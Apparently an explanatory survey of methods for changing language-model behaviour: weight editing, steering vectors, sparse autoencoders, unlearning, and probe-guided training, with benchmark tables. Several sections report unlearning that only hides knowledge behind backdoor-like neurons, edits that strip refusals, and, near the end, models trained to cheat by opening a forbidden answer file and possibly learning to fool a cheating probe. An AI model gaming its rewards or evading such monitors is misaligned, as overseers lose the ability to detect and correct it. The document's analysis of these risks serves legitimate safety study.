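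Even a cleaned TruthfulQA would reveal little about the strongest models. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-option version by January 2025, although the open models tested still had room to improve.

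## How explainable is each change?

A full explanation of a change to a model would cover what changed, why that affects the model's output, and what else it will affect. Developers can always describe what changed, because they can subtract the old weights from the new ones or print the steering vector. They have much more trouble explaining why the change affects the output, and none of the three approaches lets them predict side effects reliably.

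The descriptions also differ in how informative they are. In a model shaped like Llama-2-7B, a ROME edit consists of 15,104 numbers, all computed from one key and one value. A steering vector has 4,096 numbers and a label such as "polite". Full fine-tuning slightly changes up to 7 billion weights, and nobody chooses what any individual change should do. The developer can list the training examples, which explains the aim of the training but not how the model now achieves it.

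### Does an edit work because it is in the right place?

The usual explanation of ROME is that a middle feed-forward layer stores the fact and the edit rewrites it there. Meng and colleagues supported this with causal tracing, the experiment in which they hid a subject behind noise and restored activations one at a time. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation by tracing individual facts in GPT-J and then editing each fact at different layers. If the explanation were right, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing had the strongest effect for that fact. Some layers were much better to edit than others, but the tracing results for a fact hardly helped to predict which.

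One possible reply is that tracing finds where a model retrieves an old fact, whereas ROME writes a new one. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried editing tasks that are closer to tracing. In one, the edit only had to erase the old fact. In another, called fact forcing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer even when noise hid the subject, much as restoring an activation does in tracing. Editing success was related to the tracing results only in fact forcing, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

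An edit can produce the intended answer without changing the layer where the fact is stored. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle" whenever the prompt asks where the Space Needle is. A developer edits layer 6 so that it adds 5 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layer 15 still adds 3 for "Seattle". A test of the answer alone would give the same result if the developer had replaced the fact in layer 15.

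The paper's main result is about where to edit, so it is stronger evidence against the explanation of editing than for Nguyen and colleagues' claim of instability.

Later work suggests that where an edit is made affects how thorough it is. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Phillip Guo and colleagues, distinguishes between finding components by their effect on the output and by their role, such as looking up which sport an athlete plays. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the format of the question changed, were harder to reverse by retraining, and had fewer side effects. In the invented example, only an edit to layer 15 would remove "Seattle".

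A fact may also have no single location. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron supplies one number in a block's key and adds that number multiplied by one fixed column of the matrix W to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still understand how the model recalls it.

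The same work describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who switched it off to make the model worse at discussing hacking tools could also affect its answers about the Bible.

ROME's formula gives the exact change in the edited matrix's output, but later layers transform that change, so it does not give the effect on the generated text. The single edits that severely damaged Llama-2-7B were computed with the same kind of formula as the harmless ones.

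### Suppression or removal?

Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a fine-tuned model in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 Medium and looked for neurons whose output columns had a similar direction to the probe. Many of these columns raise the probability of swear words. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic continuations, and its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

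DPO shifted the residual stream so that the toxic neurons activated less, and it hardly changed the toxic columns. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons by 10, which makes them respond more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, so DPO had suppressed the toxic output without removing the model's ability to produce it.

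*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) examined four models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that weaker activation of toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect. Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over many other neurons. Identifying the toxic neurons, which may still be in the model, therefore leaves most of the drop in toxicity unexplained.

Wang and colleagues claim that their editing method, DINM, alters the toxic weights permanently instead of bypassing them. The edit is permanent in that it applies to every prompt until someone restores the old weights, but fine-tuning is permanent in the same way. Their evidence is the small change in a probe reading mentioned earlier. To show that the edit removes the toxic behaviour, they would have to try to bring it back, as Lee and colleagues did, and fail.

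Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous material and keep its other abilities. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine whether these methods remove knowledge, and conclude that most of the ones they tested appear to hide it instead. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they analysed 23 public models with a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The models seemed to have forgotten the material, because their accuracy had dropped towards the level of guessing while their general performance held up.

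The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still assigned the highest probability to the correct answer on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

The methods that scored best on the standard test worked like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times as strongly on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. According to Infobae, this added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer but left the knowledge in place. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. With other methods, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end, which also harmed its processing of unrelated text.

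These results do not directly test DINM or detoxification. The count of 14 is based on how the models ranked answers, and the study did not measure whether they could help anyone carry out an attack. The other nine models may also retain the knowledge in forms that this test would miss. But the study does show that a permanent change to the weights can leave the original knowledge intact despite good scores before and after the change, and Wang and colleagues' evidence for DINM is no stronger than such scores.

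Whether suppression is good enough depends on who can change the model afterwards. If a company keeps the weights private and the model stays polite under attack, users may never notice the difference between suppression and removal. If the company publishes the weights, someone can look for the suppressed neurons or train the model further. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless further training can weaken a chat model's refusals. This is easier to explain if safety training suppresses harmful answers than if it removes them.

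The neuron study raises the possibility that a trained model can't forget everything about a subject, because its knowledge of one topic connects to others. It suggests keeping dangerous information separate from the rest during the initial training. This would be awkward for toxicity, because a model that had never seen an insult might be worse at recognizing one.

### What does a steering vector's label mean?

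A developer can describe an activation intervention exactly, without claiming that it removes anything. For example, the program might move the activations at layer 14 by three units along the politeness direction. The label "politeness" is less certain, because it comes from the texts used to compute that direction.

If the polite texts are also longer than the rude ones, adding the vector might make the model's replies both longer and more polite, and the toxicity score would fall. The developer could easily take this as proof that the vector's label is correct. A better test would use short polite texts and long rude ones, to distinguish politeness from length.

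An intervention's success at a chosen location proves little about that location either. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch studied the attention heads that ITI selects to make answers more truthful. They used gradient descent to find the best intervention at given heads. Interventions at randomly chosen heads could work as well as training the whole model, so the success of ITI is weak evidence that its selected heads encode truthfulness. Hase and colleagues had found much the same problem with edits to weights.

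Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, have more confidence in steering as evidence of what a direction represents. A direction that seems to represent baseball in one collection of texts may seem to represent something else in another. They argue that if strengthening the direction makes the model write about baseball, the label doesn't merely reflect the choice of texts. That is a good reason to believe that the direction can make the model write about baseball, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction for this, or that strengthening it has no other effects. The earlier experiments on side effects showed that a vector's direction is a poor guide to which other behaviours it will change.

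### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders promise a catalogue of labelled directions, so that a developer does not have to collect contrasting texts for each property. An autoencoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = zW + b

Each row of W is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

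‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero features)

so that the rebuilt activation is accurate and uses few features.

If b is zero and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from the first two features, at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, at strength 5. The second term in the loss is smaller when only the third feature is used. If that feature responds to texts about baseball, the developer can explain the activation in one word.

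To steer, the program sets the strength of a feature f to a chosen value α and keeps everything else, including whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Because W acts linearly, this amounts to

x′ = x + (α − z_f) · d_f

where d_f is the direction of the feature. With α = 10, the activation in the example moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8). With α = 0 it moves to (0, 0). Feature steering is therefore the addition of a steering vector, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is.

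The explanation has two weak points. First, no feature describes the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Second, a language model usually writes each feature's label from texts that activate the feature, so the label describes what activates the feature, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write.

### Does explainability cost control? The AxBench results

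Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such explainable methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks in *AxBench*. They used the instruction-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 and chose two layers in each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of a published sparse autoencoder. Another language model generated 144 training examples for each concept, some with the concept and some without.

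In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction and work the concept into its reply. Each concept had ten instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the final score. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

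A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent and helpful reply that ignores the concept gets zero, as does a reply that only repeats the concept.

The table gives average steering scores. The last column shows results from a separate detection test, averaged over the same four layers. Each result is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

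| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | |
| SFT | 0.637 | 0.714 | | | 0.676 | |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
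| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting ranked first, with a large lead on the bigger model. Methods that learn by gradient descent ranked next. Of these, SFT and LoRA change weights, while LoReFT, the main version of the ReFT method described earlier, changes activations and scored slightly higher than both. Zhengxuan Wu led the work on both ReFT and AxBench, but the autoencoders' low scores do not depend on ReFT's success.

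An autoencoder's average of 0.165 means that only 8 to 17% of the steered replies scored at least 1 on all three criteria, since such a reply gets between 1 and 2 overall. For prompting on the 9-billion-parameter model, the share was at least 54%.

The detection scores confirm that a method can detect a concept well but steer poorly. The linear probe was almost as good as any method at detection but almost useless for steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Their own method, ReFT-r1, was good at both. It learns one direction per concept from the training examples and uses it for detection and steering, so a developer can use a single named vector without losing most of LoRA's performance. However, its steering score fell to 0.401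 on the deeper layer of the larger model.

Prompting worked best in AxBench, and anyone can read a prompt, so the benchmark does not show a simple trade-off between explainability and control. But reading a prompt does not show the developer how its words take effect inside the model. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a hard baseline to match because developers train such models to follow instructions. AxBench also measures how well a method adds a concept, whereas detoxification has to keep one out.

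### The rebuttal for sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the autoencoders' labels were the cause. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports. For each feature, they calculated the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active, then looked for tags that matched the posts with a high share. They dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

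They tested the result on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the selected features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their old labels still scored about as low as before, so the improvement was not due to a more lenient test. Selected features also beat random ones when both kept their old labels, which suggests that some features are better for steering, whatever their labels.

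But the LoRA score is not directly comparable, because it comes from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so the new ones were probably easier. Prompting also outscored the autoencoder features. The paper's title says that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, while its abstract claims only that they come close to LoRA.

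Keeping only the best 50 pairs also biases the result in favour of the features, because a developer who wants to reduce toxicity can't choose another topic, such as baseball, just because the autoencoder has a good feature for it. The experiment shows that some features have the effects their labels describe, which is useful for explaining a model. Jørgensen and Hansen are unenthusiastic about using feature steering in a deployed product and describe it as "controlled damage".

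### Reading the neurons directly

Several groups now argue that researchers do not need a sparse autoencoder to get readable units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the neurons of feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's. Because these neurons are already part of the model, using them avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the need to train a second network.

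Shone and Dunlap treat each neuron's output column as a ready-made steering vector and choose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. In open models, these vectors steered about as well as trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model, so such comparisons could make fine-tuning easier to explain.

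Goodfire, an AI company, makes broader claims. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) says that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, goes further in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that what looked like an arbitrary mixture of concepts in a neuron often has a common theme. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata interprets this neuron as a detector of pointy objects.

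In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sample is large enough to estimate that percentage, but what counts as one meaning depends on the reader. "Pointy objects" is a broad label, and a broad enough label could fit almost any set of inputs. A stricter test is to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron.

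Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such descriptions can be complete. In the Hindustan Times article, he warns that a neuron whose own meaning is harmless could contribute to something harmful when it fires together with another. A developer with a correct description of each neuron would know what an edit changes but could still miss side effects, because the descriptions would not cover everything the neuron does in combination with others.

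### Models that are built to be read

Mark Oskin of the University of Washington tries to make the units readable during training. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, replaces the usual neurons with pairs of detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Each pair produces two outputs:

A · B and A · (1 − B)

The two outputs stand for "A and B" and "A but not B". Suppose A detects an insult with a strength of 0.9 and B detects a quotation with a strength of 0.8. The outputs are 0.72 for an insult inside a quotation and 0.18 for an insult outside one. A developer could weaken only the second output, so that the model could still quote an insult in a news report.

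This works only if the detectors are decisive. Training therefore penalises v(1 − v), which is zero when a value v is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. But for a detector with mean μ, the average penalty is

μ(1 − μ) − variance

A useful detector that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero, but so is that of a dead detector that always returns 0. When the penalty was too strong, training produced dead detectors and the model's quality collapsed. Oskin fixed this by requiring a minimum variance for each detector.

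In the resulting model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors and 50% of the corresponding attention values were decisive and responded to context. Edits in the deep layers were 50 to 184 times as local as edits to conventional neurons, so they disturbed other computations far less. Another penalty discouraged units from firing together, and a concept that had involved 562 units then involved only one. The paper reports no loss of quality compared with a conventional model.

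If this holds up, explainability need not reduce control much, and it could make model editing more precise. But a developer would have to train a new model, because the method cannot make an existing one legible. Only about half of the feed-forward detectors had outputs that corresponded to a category of words, so even this model is easier to read on the input side than on the output side. Concentrating a concept in one unit also reduces sharing between concepts, which may make the model worse at combining them in unfamiliar ways, though Oskin has not yet measured this effect.

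## Can the methods be converted or combined?

A developer can write a fixed steering vector into a model's parameters without changing the vector's effect. Conversely, every weight change acts like a set of steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input. Some recent methods use this link to turn steering vectors into weight edits. Developers can also combine methods, for example by steering a model while fine-tuning it.

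### From a steering vector to a weight change

A linear layer turns its input x into Wx + b, where the bias b is a vector that the layer adds to every output. If a program adds a steering vector v at strength α, the output becomes

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

Replacing b with b + αv therefore has the same effect as steering. Llama models have no biases in the layers that write to the residual stream, so the developer has to add one. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a steering vector as a change to the bias. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) says that developers cannot absorb a constant offset into the weights. The two statements are compatible because a bias can hold the offset but a weight matrix alone cannot.

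A rank-one weight change adds a vector too, but the amount depends on the input:

(W + vuᵀ)x = Wx + v(uᵀx)

The number uᵀx measures how strongly the input matches u. With v = (2, 0) and u = (0, 1), the input (5, 0) gives a match of 0, so the output does not shift. For (5, 1) the output shifts by (2, 0), and for (5, 3) by (6, 0). For (5, −1) it shifts by (−2, 0), the opposite of the intended direction. If the second number in every input were 1, the rank-one change would have the same effect as adding the fixed steering vector (2, 0).

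ROME's edit has this form, and LoRA's low-rank addition is a sum of such terms:

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

A rank-16 addition therefore contains 16 steering vectors, each with its own condition on the input.

### What the equivalence leaves out

A rank-one change shifts each input in proportion to its match, so it cannot reproduce a gate's threshold. For example, no matrix can leave every input with a match below 0.5 unchanged and shift all the others by the same amount. A developer could merge RADIANT's affine map into the weights, but not the probes that determine when to apply it.

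With a merged change, a developer also loses the option of steering only some requests, or only the tokens that the model generates.

The algebra also does not show how to find a good change. ITI and LoFiT both add fixed vectors to attention heads, but LoFiT learns its vectors by gradient descent and scored far higher on TruthfulQA.

### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues compared the three forms of change directly. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they trained one feed-forward output matrix, a LoRA addition or a steering vector, then multiplied each change by a factor m. For each question they had two matched answers, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities p₊ and p₋, then

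preference = ln(p₊ / p₋)

utility = ln((p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋))

Suppose a model gives a friendly restaurant review a probability of 0.03 and a hostile one 0.01. Preference is ln 3, or about 1.1, and utility is about −3.2. Steering lowers the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001. Preference has doubled to 2.2, but utility has fallen to −4.6, and even the friendly review has become less probable. The utility measure counts only these two reviews, so a model that gave more probability to a third, equally good review would appear less capable.

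All three forms produced similar curves. Preference rose roughly in a straight line for small m, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues explain this by assuming that normal activations lie near a limited region, and that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. In simplified form, reliability is

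D(m) = 1 / (1 + m²/L)

and preference is proportional to m · D(m). With L = 4, preference is 0.8 at m = 1, peaks at 1 when m = 2, and is back at 0.8 when m = 4. Reliability meanwhile falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the stronger setting gains nothing and damages the output.

The full formula fitted the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But it has up to nine adjustable constants per curve, so a close fit to a smooth curve is only modest evidence for the explanation. The experiments covered traits and styles more than safety-critical content.

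Xu and colleagues then designed a training loss, SPLIT, that raises preference and tries to protect utility:

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

L₊ and L₋ are the usual fine-tuning losses on the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers probable, and the last one penalises the model until the preferred answer leads by a margin θ. The table gives scores from 0 to 2 on ten AxBench concepts, using the harmonic mean described in the previous section. RePS is an earlier preference-based loss.

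| Model and form | Difference in means | SFT loss | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one weight matrix | | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Gemma, LoRA | | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma, vector | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen, one weight matrix | | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Qwen, LoRA | | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen, vector | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

On Gemma, the method used to find the change mattered much more than the form of the change. With SPLIT, all three forms scored between 1.62 and 1.65, while a difference-in-means vector scored 1.06. On Qwen, the form mattered too, and vectors did best. RePS scored slightly higher than SPLIT for two of the three forms on Gemma, although the paper describes SPLIT as consistently better than the alternatives.

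### Steer2Edit: a vector that shows where to edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which attention heads and feed-forward neurons to edit. For each component with output weights W, they measure how closely its average output points along the vector v:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

where μ is the component's average input. The strength of the edit is then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

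Here ρ limits the total size of the edit and α controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, one with g = 0.1 gets 0, and one with g = −0.35 gets −0.5. The method strengthens components that contribute to the behaviour, weakens those that oppose it and leaves the rest unchanged.

The edit is a rank-one change with output direction v and input direction Wᵀv, so it scales the part of the component's output that lies along v. It doesn't require gradient descent, but the developer still has to search for good values of ρ and α.

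Sun and colleagues tested safety with harmful requests disguised by two automated attacks. They tested truthfulness by checking whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one, and measured general ability as the average accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense.

| Model and target | Version | Target score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusing attacks | Original | 49.9% | 35.5% |
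| | AlphaEdit | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| | Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | Original | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| | AlphaEdit | 39.9% | 66.3% |
| | Steer2Edit | 53.1% | 62.7% |

At equal general ability, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering baseline by an average of 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. But it lowered Llama-2's general score by about a fifth and made the model refuse some additional harmless requests. The original Llama-2 already refused 60.1% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Steer2Edit and ordinary steering each raised this to about 66%, the model refused about 28 percentage points more of the real attacks with Steer2Edit than with steering.

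A higher score on the truthfulness test is weak evidence that a model has become more truthful. A variant of the edit without the sparsity rule left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 0% on all three ability tests, but the model still scored 57.95% on truthfulness, higher than Steer2Edit's score.

AlphaEdit, the null-space method for editing facts, had almost no effect on either behaviour. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the method's restrictions, but they applied it to only one layer, so null-space edits across many layers might still work.

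In an appendix, they fine-tuned the same models on the examples used to compute the steering vectors. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but it also made the models refuse harmless questions and sharply reduced their general ability, especially on Mistral. It improved truthfulness modestly, again with noticeable side effects. Rank-one LoRA hardly changed refusal or truthfulness. The training sets were small and contained only examples of the desired behaviour, so these results do not show how fine-tuning would do with more data and ordinary questions mixed in.

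Rank-one LoRA could represent the same edits as Steer2Edit. All the heads in a layer share one steering vector, so Steer2Edit's changes to them add up to a rank-one change of that layer's attention output matrix. The same is true of the neurons in a feed-forward block. Sun and colleagues attribute LoRA's weak results to limited capacity, but the algebra suggests that the training did not find these edits.

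### Training-free task vectors

A task vector normally requires a fine-tuned copy of the model. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, compute a substitute, called a TFTV, from a steering vector. They decompose a weight matrix W into singular values σᵢ, which measure how strongly it amplifies certain directions, and the corresponding input directions vᵢ. The edit is

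W′ = W + α · s · rᵀ, with r = Σᵢ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

where s is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and μ is the layer's average input. The signs guarantee that the average input moves along s and not against it. For example, let W have 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let μ = (2, −1). Then r = (3, −1), and the average input has a match of 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. An unusual input such as (−1, 0) has a match of −3 and moves the wrong way.

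The update s · rᵀ is also as large as W, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so setting α to 0.1 changes each matrix by a tenth of its size.

Perin and colleagues tried to suppress evil, hallucination and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They prompted the model to show each trait, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the results of suppressing all three together. Contrastive weight steering uses fine-tuned copies of the model, as ordinary task vectors do.

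| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Activation steering | 17.05 | 56.22 | 28.34 | 67.04 | 55.04 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.51 | 12.46 | 2.11 | 39.32 | 32.30 |
| TFTV | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 68.36 | 79.15 |
| Ordinary task vectors | 0.25 | 44.71 | 6.16 | 59.62 | 32.90 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0.00 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 61.39 | 1.52 |

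TFTVs removed nearly all of the elicited behaviour and left both ability scores intact, but on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct the same combination lowered the GSM8K score from 78.54% to 69.60%, mostly because of the hallucination edit. Perin and colleagues tuned each method's strength to amplify a trait and then reversed the sign, so a method tuned for suppression might do better.

The effect on ordinary questions was much smaller. The edit that lowered Llama's hallucination score from 97.53 to 1.85 raised its TruthfulQA MC1 score only from 37.58% to 39.17%. Evidently, correcting a model's misconceptions is harder than stopping it from inventing facts when a prompt encourages it to.

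TFTVs also beat steering when both acted at the same layer with the same range of coefficients, probably because a TFTV's shift varies with the input. Perin and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from encoding the change in the weights, but a fixed vector stored in a bias would behave exactly like steering, so storage cannot be the reason.

### Does a change written into the weights last?

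Developers often fine-tune a model again after someone has edited it. Glass and colleagues tested whether embedded steering survives this in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used the edits

W′ = W − a · ddᵀW and W′ = W + a · ddᵀW

where d is a direction of length 1. The first is the projection edit described earlier, with an adjustable strength a, and they used it to suppress refusals. The second strengthens whatever the matrix writes along d, and they used it to make answers shorter. Then they trained all the weights further, either by SFT on a general collection of instructions or by RLHF.

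| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After later SFT | After later RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

SFT undid 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, even though only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. Yet SFT reversed at most 0.79% of the weight edit in any run. Most of the shortening remained after SFT on average, but it disappeared in SOLAR-10.7B. RLHF left both behaviours almost unchanged. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results do not show that RLHF generally disturbs edits less than SFT.

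A behaviour can return even while the edit that removed it stays in place. Suppose a model refuses when the first number of an activation exceeds 2, and an edit sets that number to 0. Later training could teach the next layers to refuse when the second number exceeds 3. Refusals would come back, but someone inspecting the edited matrix would find nothing wrong. Glass and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, but they did not trace how the behaviour returned.

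How much of the old behaviour returned seemed to depend on how strongly the new data opposed the edit. If that holds for toxicity, a model edited to be polite could become rude again after training on data that includes a few insults. Glass and colleagues advise developers to retest the behaviour after any further training. A developer who steers the model at inference time can instead compute a new vector for the retrained model.

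### Steering during training or afterwards

Some combinations apply two methods at once. A prompt and RADIANT together, for example, did better on TruthfulQA than either alone. Steering can also change the effects of fine-tuning. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are differences in mean activations for character traits such as sycophancy, and a program can compute them from a description of the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can subtract such a vector after fine-tuning to correct an unwanted change, or add it during fine-tuning to prevent the change.

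Adding the unwanted trait during training can keep the weights from encoding it. Suppose the training examples pull activations 3 units along the sycophancy direction. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights so that they produce this shift. If the program adds the 3 units during training, the loss no longer pushes the weights to produce them. When the developer removes the vector afterwards, most of the sycophancy disappears too. Inoculation, described earlier, applies the same idea with a prompt instead of a vector.

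Steering after fine-tuning can overshoot, because the fine-tuned weights may add the 3 units only on some prompts, while a fixed vector subtracts them on every prompt. When Perin and colleagues used persona vectors as their steering baseline, suppressing one trait lowered MMLU scores by about 1 point at most and GSM8K scores by up to 4.2 points. Suppressing three traits in Llama-3.1 lowered its GSM8K score by 22 points. The traits in these tests came from prompts, so these losses could differ after harmful fine-tuning.

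Steering during training avoids this drawback because the finished model runs without the vector. But the model learns its task with shifted activations and then performs it without the shift, which may cause a different problem. To measure the effect, a developer could fine-tune one copy with the vector and one without, then compare their scores on the new task and on general tests.

### Probe signals as a training reward

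A probe can guide fine-tuning as well as steering. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), researchers at Goodfire used a probe to find claims that a model had probably made up, and rewarded the model for correcting them. Gemma-3-12B-IT became 58% less likely to hallucinate and kept its scores on standard benchmarks. That figure includes the effect of using the probe while the model runs, so the new weights account for only part of the reduction.

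Goodfire's November 2026 paper extends the idea to cheating. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment in which models had to solve mathematics puzzles and were told not to open a file containing the answers. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty based on a probe for cheating and claims that this sharply reduces cheating. In early tests, the method also made models less inclined to flatter users.

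The risk is that the model learns to deceive the probe. Let the reward be

(1 if the answer is correct) − 0.8 × (probe score)

If cheating always succeeds and the probe scores it at 0.9, the reward is 0.28. Honest work that succeeds 40% of the time, with a probe score of 0.05, gets a higher average reward of 0.36. But cheating with activations that the probe scores at only 0.1 gets 0.92, and training would favour this kind of cheating if the model ever came across it.

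*goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection and leaves open whether Goodfire's approach avoids it. Goodfire's blog post *Features as Rewards* reports that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. A possible safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model while that copy reads the trained model's text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does this to train a model that writes practice tasks. The trained model then cannot raise its reward just by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to write text that misleads the probe. A frozen copy may also miss cheating that leaves no trace in the text.

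The November experiments used models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest current systems. Co-author Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate. A larger model might also be better at finding activations that the probe misses, and Booth reports no test at that scale.
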